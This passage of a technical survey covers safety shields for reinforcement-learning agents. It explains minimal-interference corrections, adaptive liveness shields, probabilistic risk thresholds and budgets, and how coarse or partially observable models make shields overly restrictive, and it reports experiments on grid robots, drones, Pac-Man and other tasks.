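Which correction counts as smallest depends on how the designer encodes the actions. Suppose a cooling fan has levels 0 to 7, written as three binary digits, and safety requires at least level 4. The agent asks for level 3, or 011. Level 4 (100) differs from this in all three digits, but level 7 (111) differs in only one, so a shield that minimizes Hamming distance runs the fan at full speed.

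Choosing the closest action now may also make further corrections necessary. In the earlier example, the controller that requests green on both roads might be equally likely at the next step to request green on the farm road alone or on the highway alone. If the shield has kept the farm road on green, a request for the highway requires another correction, to one light, whereas either request is legal if the shield has turned both roads red.

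| Correction | Expected lights changed | Expected steps changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the farm road on green | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Turn both roads red | 2 | 1 |

A shield that counts lights should therefore keep the farm road on green, and a shield that counts steps should turn both roads red. Each choice is minimally interfering under the measure its shield uses.

Pandya and Wakankar (2020), in *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields*, compute shields that look ahead. They first compute the maximally permissive supervisor, which contains every output that the hard requirements allow. From these outputs, they select the one with the lowest expected deviation over the next H steps, averaged over all possible inputs. With H = 0, the shield considers only the current step, as does an earlier design for bursts of errors. They report that a longer horizon improves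 performance significantly. They can also add a limit such as k-stabilisation to the hard requirements, but a stronger requirement often leaves the shield fewer outputs to choose from and never gives it more.

A cost-based shield weighs interference against performance. The designer assigns a cost to each change of action and another to each undesirable situation, such as a long queue at a junction. The shield minimises

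λ · (average interference cost) + (1 − λ) · (average performance cost),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. It treats the agent as an adversary, so the resulting bound holds for any agent. Suppose a change of lights has an interference cost of 1 and reduces the performance cost of the next step from 3 to 1. Looking at that step alone, the change pays if λ < 2(1 − λ), which means λ < 2/3. With a higher λ, the shield leaves the controller alone. With a lower one, it overrules an action that is perfectly safe, which a maximally permissive safety shield never does. Cost-based shields therefore suit goals where a bad choice is expensive but not catastrophic, and a designer who also needs strict safety has to confine the choice to the winning region.

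### A fork where the two aims conflict

Suppose a warehouse robot reaches a fork. The left branch is a narrow corridor, five cells long, with shelves on both sides, and the right branch is a wide aisle. The robot's planner proposes turning left, and would then steer towards a shelf in each cell of the corridor. The shield can correct this every time, so the corridor lies in the winning region and turning left is safe. The planner would need no correction in the wide aisle.

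| Shield's decision at the fork | Corrections at the fork | Corrections afterwards | Total | Forbids a safe action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the left turn | 0 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Block the left turn | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A maximally permissive shield has to allow the turn, but a shield that minimises the total number of corrections has to block it, so no shield can meet both goals. A better replacement rule doesn't help, because the conflict arises before the planner has proposed anything unsafe.

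A designer has to predict the planner's behaviour to decide whether to block the turn. If the planner steers towards a shelf with probability q in each cell, allowing the turn leads to 5q corrections on average, and blocking is better only if q is above 0.2. If the planner later learns to drive straight, the block restricts it unnecessarily. A maximally permissive shield can be built without such a prediction, from the specification and the abstraction alone. This is a strong argument for permissiveness while an agent is still learning. The case for counting corrections is better when the controller is finished and its faults are known.

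The definitions above lead to different decisions at the fork. Bloem and colleagues' optimal shield lets the robot turn left because a violation is still avoidable at that point. In their definition, "only if necessary" takes precedence over "as little as possible". Pandya and Wakankar's method can block the turn. Suppose three of the four possible actions in each corridor cell are unsafe, and the calculation treats all four as equally likely. The expected number of corrections is then 0.75 per cell. With H = 1, this is less than the single correction needed to block the turn at the fork, so the method allows the turn. With H = 2, the expected number is 1.5, so the method blocks it.

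Counting corrections also treats them all as equal. Five small steering corrections leave the robot on the route it chose, while the one correction at the fork sends it somewhere else. If the package is at the end of the corridor, the shield with the lower count has disrupted the task more. The designer can penalize route changes more heavily, but the outcome then depends on the size of that penalty.

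### STARs: spreading interference over time

A shield can't usefully apply the rule "intervene only if necessary" to a liveness property. For example, a robot that has to keep returning to a charging station can always wait one more step without violating the property. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which intervene gradually. They work on trained policies that give each action a probability, and they shift these probabilities a little more each time the agent puts off an obligation.

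The obligations come from a strategy template, which marks actions as unsafe, as co-live (allowed only finitely often) or as members of a live group (needed again and again). Let μ(a) be the probability that the policy gives action a in the current state. The shield first computes an adjusted weight:

| Kind of action | Adjusted weight | Meaning of the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 | – |
| Co-live | μ(a) − γ · c | c: times the agent has already taken a in this state |
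| In live group H | μ(a) + γ · c | c: visits to H's starting states since the agent last took an action from H |
| Any other | μ(a) | – |

Here γ is the enforcement parameter, not the discount factor. The shield then sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. Next, it removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold θ, rescales again, and lets the agent draw its action from the resulting distribution.

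As an example, suppose a robot collects rewards by staying in a cell, which its policy does with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it moves towards the charging station, and this move belongs to a live group. Let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After c visits without the move, its probability is (0.1 + 0.1c)/(1 + 0.1c):

| Visits without the move | Probability of moving | Probability of staying |
|---|---|---|
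| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% |
| 50 | 85% | 15% |
| 170 | 100% | 0% |

The shield lowers the chance that the robot is still in the cell after five decisions from 59 to 25 per cent. At 170 visits, the probability of staying falls to θ, and the shield no longer allows staying. With γ = 1, this happens at 17 visits. The counter resets to zero when the robot moves.

The threshold turns "very probably" into "certainly", but it can also remove harmless actions. If a policy gives a harmless action a probability of 4 per cent, a threshold of 0.05 removes it even in states where the specification imposes no requirements. A designer therefore has to keep both θ and γ small.

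The rule limits how many times a co-live action can be used. With γ = 0.1, the action's weight reaches zero after at most ten uses. In the two-state game that has no most permissive strategy, the shield would therefore allow at most ten returns to the losing state. A smaller γ would allow more, so no positive γ gives the most permissive shield. The impossibility result still applies to STARs, but users can choose how permissive the shield is by setting γ.

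### What the theorems guarantee

Anand and colleagues assume that the original policy gives every available action a positive probability. Otherwise a policy might put all its probability on an unsafe action, and the shield would have nothing left to rescale. A designer can make a deterministic policy meet this condition by adding a small probability to every action.

Under this assumption, the shielded policy follows the template for any positive γ. Every run that starts in the winning region then satisfies the specification if the designer treated chance as an adversary when computing the template, or satisfies it with probability 1 if the designer treated chance as random. Both computations need only the graph of possible transitions, not the transition probabilities, the rewards or the inner workings of the policy.

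Anand and colleagues then define minimal interference in two ways. One concerns finite histories. For every length l and every ε > 0, there are values of γ and θ such that each history of length l that can still lead to success keeps almost its original probability:

Pr(history with shield) > Pr(history without shield) − ε.

In the proof, no counter can exceed l after l steps, so a sufficiently small γ keeps every adjustment small up to that point. But the required γ depends on l, so the theorem doesn't guarantee closeness over an infinite run. That guarantee couldn't hold for every policy, because a policy that neglects its goal has to change eventually.

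The other definition adapts the interference cost of cost-based shields and averages it over the whole run. The cost at each step is the total variation distance between the original and the shielded action probabilities, multiplied by a weight between 0 and W. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, and it equals the smallest possible probability that the two chosen actions differ. For any ε > 0, suitable parameters keep the expected long-run average cost below ε if the template contains no unsafe or co-live actions. This condition is necessary because the shield must correct a policy at every step if the policy always chooses an unsafe action, however small γ is.

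The proof also gives an explicit bound,

½ · W · |A|² · θ + W · |A| · γ/(1 − m)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and m is the highest probability, short of certainty, with which the original policy skips a live group in one of its starting states. With four actions, W = 1 and m = 0.9, the bound is 8θ + 400γ. To guarantee an average cost below 0.1 with θ = 0.001, γ has to be below 0.00023. The more a policy neglects its obligations, the weaker the shield has to be to keep the bound low.

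Under both definitions, the designer can make interference as small as they like, but no shield attains the minimum. At γ = 0, the shield makes no adjustments for liveness and so no longer guarantees it.

Similar theorems hold for reward. If every state is in the winning region, then for any ε > 0 the shielded policy can achieve a discounted reward within ε of the original policy's. Discounting makes rewards after some step B negligible, so the proof only needs to apply the theorem on finite histories to the first B steps. If some states are losing, Anand and colleagues suggest using a pre-shield to train the policy inside the winning region.

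Average reward requires more conditions, because rewards in the distant future count as much as early ones. For the goal of visiting a set of states infinitely often, the agent must also be able to reach every state from every other state. If a robot could reach the charging station only through a one-way door that leads away from all rewards, any shield that enforced charging would make the robot lose the whole reward, whatever the value of γ. General LTL specifications also require that, from every state with a losing priority, the agent can reach a state with a winning priority that outranks it.

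These conditions make the average-reward theorem weaker than it looks. If the agent can get from any state to any other and its policy tries every action with positive probability, it visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1 even without a shield. Anand and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the visits may be extremely rare. The shield adds control over their frequency. *Follow the STARs* (2026), the later version of the work by Anand, Nayak and colleagues, includes a theorem for templates that treat chance as an adversary. It guarantees that, with suitable parameters, every run visits the goal at least a fraction δ of the time, for any δ up to 1 divided by the number of states. This theorem may need a large γ, while the average-reward theorem needs a small one, so a designer can't in general have both guarantees at once.

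### Results with robots on a grid

To measure this trade-off, Anand and colleagues generated 383 square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells and random walls. On each grid they trained a robot to maximise its average reward. The shield then had to make it keep visiting a set of goal cells that played no part in the training. The distance between rewards and goals was 10 to 20 per cent of the grid's side in 194 "close" grids and 70 to 90 per cent in the other 189, the "far" grids. Each test lasted 100,000 steps from a random starting position.

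As γ rose from 0.001 to 1, the robot visited the goal cells more often, from almost never to roughly a third of all steps at the top of the plotted range. The average reward fell further below its maximum, and it fell faster on the far grids, where each trip to a goal keeps the robot away from the rewards for longer.

They also compared the shield with simply making the policy more random everywhere. The more random robot reached the goal cells only by wandering into them, and adding randomness could not raise its visits above a very low rate. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited them far more often because the shield shifts the policy's probabilities toward the goal. The amount of interference is therefore a poor measure by itself. The tests include no other liveness shield, since the closest existing tool was not available.

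Because γ is a parameter of the shield, not the policy, an operator can change it during a run. A robot with a full battery can work with a low γ and switch to a high one when the charge runs low. The shield can also take on a new goal without retraining, as long as all the goals together are achievable from the robot's current state.

The 2026 version adds tests on larger games and with a rougher model. In a simulated kitchen with two cooks, the program computed shields for games with 68,000 to 2.2 million states, taking about an hour for the larger ones. In another test, a simulated lunar lander had been trained to touch down safely anywhere, and the shield had to bring it to a randomly placed landing pad. The lander's real dynamics have eight continuous dimensions, but the abstraction was a 60-by-60 grid of positions on which each action moves the lander by one cell. Over 200 landings,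 the lander reached the pad 10.5 per cent of the time without a shield, 31 per cent with a safety shield that tried to prevent landings elsewhere, and 87 per cent with STARs. The grid doesn't describe the lander's true motion, so none of the theorems applies and the result is evidence only about this simulation.

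## Shields that accept a bounded risk

The safety games behind most of these shields treat chance as an adversary, so an event that happens once in a million flights counts as much as one that happens every day. Suppose a drone's motor has a tiny chance of failing at each step, and a failure makes the drone crash. The adversary would make the motor fail at once, so every airborne state lies outside the winning region. The only safe behaviour is to stay on the ground, and if the drone is already flying, the shield has no action to allow.

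Könighofer and colleagues describe the same difficulty with sensors and actuators that rarely fail. Leaving the failures out of the model makes it too optimistic, and assuming they always happen makes it too pessimistic to be useful. A probabilistic shield instead uses the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process and allows an action if its risk is low enough.

### Risk within a horizon

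The risk of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues assume that it will then act as safely as possible. Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For every other state, x(s, 0) = 0, and for h ≥ 1

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1), summed over all next states s′,

x(s, h) = the minimum of risk(s, a, h) over all actions a.

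Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The shield allows a if risk(s, a, h) is at most a threshold ε. Computation time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h. If every action's risk exceeds ε, the shield needs a fallback.

In the drone grid, flying north from the dangerous cell 4A leads to 4B with probability p and into a building otherwise, so the risk of this move is (1 − p) + p · x(4B, h − 1). With p = 0.95 and a horizon of one step, the risk is 5 per cent. A shield with ε = 0.05 allows the move, while one with ε = 0 blocks it, as the safety game does.

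The horizon is finite because small risks add up. If every step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is about 2 per cent over 20 steps but more than 99.99 per cent over 10,000. With an infinite horizon, a probabilistic shield would be almost as restrictive as an absolute one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time an emergency procedure takes.

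### A four-state thought experiment

The threshold limits the risk ahead at each decision, not the risk of the whole run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that passes through four successive states and chooses action A or B in each. A always leads safely to the next state. B does so with probability 0.9 and leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total probability of reaching a bad state over the four steps to 0.1, so a policy that uses B at most once satisfies it.

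| Rule for B | Highest possible total risk | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow it | 34.4% | Blocks nothing |
| Allow it once | 10% | Blocks a second B even if the first went well |
| Never allow it | 0% | Blocks B even where the limit leaves room for it |

The threshold rule leads to the first row. After choosing B, the agent can choose A in all remaining states, so the lowest achievable risk is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0 = 0.1, which is within the limit. The calculation starts afresh in the next state and gives 0.1 again. An agent that chooses B all four times survives with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so its total risk is about 34 per cent.

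In a safety game, checking each step separately is enough to keep the whole run safe, because a run that always stays in the winning region never violates the specification. When a shield instead limits the probability of a violation at each step, the agent can use the full limit at every step, so the risk over the whole run can exceed that limit.

Allowing B only once keeps the total risk within the limit, but it blocks later actions because of risks the agent has already survived. A second B is no more dangerous than the first, so Könighofer and colleagues prefer the threshold rule. The total matters more to someone who operates many agents. If 1,000 drones choose B whenever they are allowed to, the operator can expect to lose 344 under the threshold rule and 100 under the rule that allows B only once.

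Never allowing B works here because A is always available. Könighofer and colleagues note that, in general, a shield this cautious can block every action even when safe policies exist.

### A drone in the wind

Könighofer and colleagues tested the threshold rule on a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell of the grid has its own wind direction, and the wind pushes the drone in that direction with a probability of 5 per cent. Three agents learned with pre-shields that had a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 respectively, and a fourth learned without a shield.

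The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where a collision was fairly likely. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, the agent still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With ε = 0, it took the longest route, around the outside, and earned a lower final reward.

Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training, but the reward didn't fall steadily with the threshold. Both shielded agents that were allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent and the agent with ε = 0. One reason is that the shield removes the riskiest routes from the search but leaves most of the useful ones. The reward function also penalised collisions, so avoiding them could make up for a slightly longer route.

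The thresholds don't bound the probability of a collision over a whole delivery. A drone with ε = 0.05 can take a new risk at each step, like the agent in the thought experiment.

### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A fixed threshold is awkward in states where even the safest action is risky. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a in state s if

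δ · risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. If the safest action has a risk of 2 per cent, the limit is 4 per cent, and if it has a risk of 30 per cent, the limit is 60. The shield always leaves at least one action, but it tolerates the most risk where the situation is already worst. If some action has no risk at all, it blocks every action that has any, whatever positive value δ takes.

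This shield doesn't bound the total risk either, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They also consider a stricter rule that assumes the worst later choices and applies a fixed threshold. That rule would give a guarantee, but it could leave the agent with no allowed action. In the thought experiment, it would block even A in the first state, because three later uses of B would carry a risk of 27 per cent.

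To test the relative threshold, they used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. They first learned a model of the ghosts' behaviour from smaller mazes. The dots don't affect safety, so the shield's model could omit them, which reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² for the classic maze. The shield looked ten steps ahead. Collecting a dot earned 10 points, each step cost 1, and the game ended with 500 points for collecting all dots or a loss of 500 for being caught. The results are averages over 300 training games:

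| Maze size | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the score, but the agent won no games. Several ghosts can encircle the agent over more than ten steps, and by the time the danger comes within the shield's horizon, it may be too late to escape.

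In a second experiment, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse and carry them past other forklifts to the exit. Jansen and colleagues applied the shield only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Without a shield, the average score was −186 and the forklift completed 16 per cent of its runs. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to −28 and 31 per cent, and shielding eight raised them to 420 and 71 per cent. Shielding more crossings had little further effect.

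Both experiments used simple learning agents. In Pac-Man, the agent knew only the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close. The scores also come from training, when an unshielded agent makes most of its mistakes. The experiments therefore show that a shield helps a weak agent early in training, but not how much it would help a stronger or fully trained one.

Jansen and colleagues also let the shield adjust δ. If the agent stops making progress, the shield lowers δ to allow more actions, then restores the old value once progress resumes. This can free an agent that the shield has trapped in a corner, but the agent takes more risk while it is stuck.

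### Computing the risk at run time

Building the shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took five and a half hours, because the program had to assess every action in every state in advance. Many of these states never occur in a given run. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) postpones this assessment until the agent needs it.

The method relies on many agents not having to decide at every step. A robot that enters a corridor, for example, has no real choice until it reaches the other end. Meanwhile, the shield builds a small model of the near future and computes the risk of each option at the next crossing. Other robots keep moving during this time, so the shield has to compute these risks for every arrangement they might be in when the robot arrives. At the crossing, the shield looks up the actual arrangement and blocks the options whose risk is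 too high compared with the safest one.

Tests on a two-player version of the computer game Snake showed that the shield could be ready in time and improve learning. The method can handle larger and changing environments, but it uses the same relative threshold, so its guarantee has the same gap.

### Permissive controllers with probabilities

In work on permissive controllers, the limit applies to the whole run. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) compute multi-strategies, which assign a set of allowed actions to each state. A multi-strategy is sound if every policy that chooses only allowed actions satisfies the specification, whatever the environment does. The specification can limit either the probability of reaching certain states or an expected total, such as the number of moves a robot needs.

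As in the parity games of Bouyer and colleagues, blocked actions incur penalties, and the aim is to find a sound multi-strategy with the lowest penalty. A static penalty sums the penalties for blocked actions over all states. A dynamic penalty is the expected sum along a run, so blocking an action in a rarely visited state adds little to it.

The multi-strategies are memoryless, so in the thought experiment they can't depend on whether the agent has already used B. They can therefore allow B in only one of the four states. If each blocked B adds 1 to the penalty, the static penalty is 3.

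Randomisation can lower the penalty. Suppose the limit on the total risk is 0.05 instead of 0.1. A single use of B then exceeds the limit, so a deterministic multi-strategy has to block B everywhere, for a penalty of 4. A randomised multi-strategy can toss a coin in one state and offer B only on heads. The total risk is then at most 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05, and the expected penalty falls to 3.5. A deterministic multi-strategy may leave part of the limit unused because it has to block an action always or never. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, a robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average, and randomisation reduces the lowest penalty from 1 to 0.7.

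With static penalties, however, there may be no best randomised multi-strategy. Dräger and colleagues prove this with an agent that can stay in a state or leave it, but must eventually leave. Blocking "stay" with any positive probability makes the agent leave with probability 1, and the penalty equals the blocking probability. The designer can therefore bring the penalty as close to zero as they like, but at zero the agent may stay forever. A best deterministic multi-strategy always exists, because there are only finitely many.

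Finding a best multi-strategy is also harder than computing the threshold rule, because whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on what the multi-strategy allows in other states. Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. They translate it into a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the deterministic case, one variable per state and action is 1 if the multi-strategy allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. Standard solvers produce a series of sound and increasingly permissive solutions, so an engineer can stop the solver early and use the latest solution.

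### Why no shield allows every safe policy

Memory alone doesn't restore maximal permissiveness. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves this with a five-state model. In essence, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and an action that always leads to a bad state, and the limit on total risk is 0.5.

A policy that takes the bad action only in the left room, or only in the right room, has a total risk of 0.5 and is therefore safe. A maximally permissive shield would have to allow both policies. But in the left room, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in the right one, so it would also allow a policy that takes the bad action in both rooms and is certain to fail.

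An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches outside the current run. It adds up the extra risk taken along the run, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it, and blocks any choice that would push the sum over the limit. In the thought experiment, the first B adds 0.1 and a second would add 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows an agent that never randomises to choose B only once. In the two-room example, the bad action adds 0.5 in either room, and the shield allows it in both. An optimistic shield permits every safe policy but doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit.

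A pessimistic shield uses the worst case for the other branches. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in the experiments the shield allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow.

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. They keep the risk within the limit and can't allow any further policy without breaking it. One saturated shield allows the bad action in the left room and another allows it in the right, and neither is more permissive than the other. To approximate such a shield, the program starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through the agent's recorded choices and permits each one if the highest total risk across all permitted behaviour stays within the limit. The order matters because choices permitted earlier can leave less of the allowed risk for later ones.

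The program can also learn from the agent's choices during operation, as long as it updates the shield only between episodes. If it updated the shield within an episode, it would allow the bad action in whichever room the agent reached, and the total risk would again be 1.

In one test, a drone had to make a delivery with a total risk of at most 20 per cent. The drone's policy had been trained for reward alone and had a risk of 24 per cent without a shield:

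| Shield | Total risk | Share of the agent's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed margin above the lowest risk at each step | 24% | 100% |
| Updated between episodes | 16% | 54% |
| Built from recorded choices | 20% | 66% |
| Built from recorded choices, memoryless | 5% | 24% |

The fixed margin had no effect here, and the risk exceeded the limit. It did better in a larger drone model, where it allowed 92 per cent of actions at a risk of 14 per cent, while the shield built from recorded choices allowed 74 per cent. A rule for single steps can therefore be both safe and more permissive, but confirming this requires computing the total risk for the agent in question. Memory and updates also slow a shield down, though even the slowest one here answered more than 700 queries a second.

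### Giving the agent a risk budget

The problem with the two rooms disappears if the agent has to announce its plans. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to each state, which is the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole run. At each step the agent chooses an action a and also a budget q(s′) for every possible next state s′. The choice is valid if

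Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q

and if no q(s′) is below the lowest achievable risk from s′. The agent may also choose at random between actions, provided that the inequality holds on average.

In the thought experiment, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it chooses B, the bad state needs a budget of 1, which uses 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 and leaves nothing for later. If it chooses A, it can keep the full 0.1. With the two rooms, the agent has to divide its budget before chance picks a room. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both. The shield in each room then has access to the amount reserved for the other room. The impossibility proof doesn't cover this design because it applies to shields that use only the past of the current run.

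Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the extended model stays within the risk limit, even during training. If the lowest achievable risks are exact, the best policy in this model also achieves as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. Exact values can take a lot of computation, so in practice the shield uses slight overestimates, which keep the guarantee but may exclude some safe policies. The usual method, value iteration, approaches the true risks from below and could make a state look safer than it is, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that also computes upper bounds.

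The shield kept to its risk limit, set between 0.1 and 5 per cent, on all six test tasks. On most tasks the agent learned slightly more slowly than without a shield. The difference was much larger in two grid worlds where the agent had to get past a field of lava. The unshielded agent learned almost at once to go straight ahead, whereas the shielded agent had to discover a safer route. Choosing budgets also gives the learning algorithm more to explore, although no task needed more than 100,000 steps. Two standard methods that learn to respect a constraint without a shield earned clearly less reward.

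The guarantee requires correct transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement with a robust model, learned from data, that covers a range of possible probabilities instead of a single estimate. Under mild assumptions, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in this model. With high confidence, these policies are also safe in the real environment, during and after learning. As more data narrow the range, the agent can approach the best reward that the risk limit permits.

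## How a coarse or incomplete model makes a shield forbid safe actions

Even a maximally permissive shield can forbid actions that are safe in the real environment if its model includes behavior that never occurs. In the water tank, this happens when the real outflow stays below the model's limit. Leaving out something that the environment can do is worse, because the shield may then allow a dangerous action. Designers who want a guarantee therefore include behavior that may never occur, which can make the shield more restrictive than necessary.

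### Merged states

An abstraction merges real states that differ in some detail. An action counts as safe in a merged state only if it is safe in every real state it represents. If a model records only a car's position, a car parked one metre from a wall and a car at the same spot moving too fast to stop are in the same merged state. That state is losing, so no action in it counts as safe, even for the parked car.

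Two metres from the wall, a fast car that brakes still rolls closer, into the state that the model has just marked as losing. Two metres is therefore losing as well, then three, and so on until no winning region is left. A real car slows down as it brakes, but this model cannot represent the lower speed.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which an agent has to keep a simulated ball bouncing but can hit it only when it is at least four metres up. A model with the ball's energy and velocity gave a working shield with 650 states. With height in place of velocity, the model marked every state unsafe, because energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling.

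Adding the missing variable solves the problem but enlarges the model. Ten speed levels make the car's model ten times as big. Leaving a variable out can also cause the opposite error. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that computes shields automatically and gives every omitted variable its initial value. If the car starts out parked and the user omits its speed, the tool treats every car as parked, and the shield allows unsafe actions.

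### An environment assumed to be hostile

A model may let the environment make moves that it never would in practice. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) computes a shield for a car that must follow another as closely as possible. In the model, the front car can accelerate and decelerate freely and even drive backwards. If the front car is close or reversing at high speed, the shield makes a stationary car behind it reverse too. A model in which the front car never reverses would allow a shorter gap.

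Modeling other agents as hostile doesn't always worsen performance. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' experiments, a delivery drone shares its grid with a second drone, which is modeled as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never crashed, learned in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed, and ended with a similar reward.

When the model's assumption about the environment makes the shield forbid safe actions, the designer can restrict what the environment may do in the model. Suppose a warehouse robot needs three seconds to cross a lane used by carts. If the model allows carts to travel at 2 metres a second, the shield has to block the crossing whenever a cart is less than 6 metres away. If the carts have a speed limit of 1 metre a second and the model includes it, that distance falls to 3 metres, but the guarantee no longer covers a cart that breaks the limit. The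 other remedy is to set a risk threshold, which requires known or estimated probabilities.

### Hidden state

The shields described so far have direct access to the current state. A robot with imperfect sensors often can't tell which state it is in. The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which different states can give the agent the same observation. From its past actions and observations, the agent can compute a belief, a probability for each state it might be in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields that use only the belief's support, the set of states with nonzero probability.

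The shield allows an action if every support that could result from it is winning. Suppose a robot is in cell 1 or cell 2, and there is a trap south of cell 2. The support, which is the set of cells the robot could be in, is {1, 2}, so the shield blocks "south" even if there is a 99 per cent chance that the robot is in cell 1. The shield doesn't need the probabilities, because it can update the support using only the graph of possible transitions, and Carr and colleagues rely on a theorem that two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing.

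In the test task Obstacle, an agent in a maze of traps didn't know which of two columns it was in. It had learned to value going south at 784 and going west, the next best action, at 733. Going south was much better in one column but risky in the other. The unshielded agent went south twice and hit a trap. A shield rules out such risky moves, including those that would have turned out well.

More information shrinks the support, the set of states the agent might be in, so the shield can allow more actions. In the task Evade, an agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked moves south and east, and the agent used a turn to scan. Using supports can also require a lot of computation, because n states can form up to 2ⁿ − 1 different supports. For the six test tasks, which had 37 to 5,976 states, computing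 the shield took 2 to 167 seconds.

### Why reaching the goal takes a fairness assumption

Carr and colleagues' specifications require the agent never to enter a bad state and to reach a goal state with probability 1. A shield that enforces only the first requirement can leave the agent where every action is blocked. Their shield therefore also keeps the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach the goal with probability 1.

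Blocking dead ends doesn't make the agent reach the goal, so Carr and colleagues also assume that the policy is fair, meaning that in any situation that recurs infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A policy that gives every allowed action a positive probability is fair. They prove that every fair policy that obeys the shield satisfies the whole specification.

The reason is easiest to see if the agent takes each allowed action with at least some fixed probability. From every winning support, some sequence of allowed actions leads to the goal. Because there are finitely many supports, there is some n and some p above zero such that the agent reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least p from any of them. The chance of missing the goal in k consecutive periods of n steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. But with p = 0.01 and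 n = 20, this argument guarantees only that the average is at most 2,000 steps, and most of the test episodes ended after 100 steps.

Requiring the agent to reach a goal also makes the guarantee more sensitive to errors in the model. When the shield only has to avoid unsafe states, modeled transitions that never occur can at worst make it too cautious. With a goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because the only modeled path to the goal might depend on one that never occurs.

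### Learning when rewards are rare

In most of the six tasks, the agent earned a positive reward only at the end, which makes learning by trial and error hard because an untrained agent rarely gets that far. In Evade, an agent moving at random reached the door about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 with one.

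The shield also sped up learning in most tasks. In Avoid, where the agent must get past patrolling robots, agents without help from the model learned to wait in a corner that the patrols couldn't reach. This earned −100, compared with 991 for the best policy.

Carr and colleagues tested whether the agent benefits from the blocking itself or only from the information in the model. They gave unshielded agents the support as an extra input. This improved learning, but less than shielding did, and the agents still committed safety violations. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that received its observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed still did worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation.

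In Evade, the shield helped little with training because it mostly prevented collisions that were already very improbable. In Refuel, it could make performance worse. A rover with noisy readings of its position and battery has to cross a grid, and the shield sends it back to recharge whenever it might otherwise be stranded. In episodes of fewer than 13 steps, the shielded rover never got across, while the unshielded one often did by risking an empty battery. The difference faded with longer episodes, which gave the shielded rover time for several attempts.

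### Switching the shield off after learning

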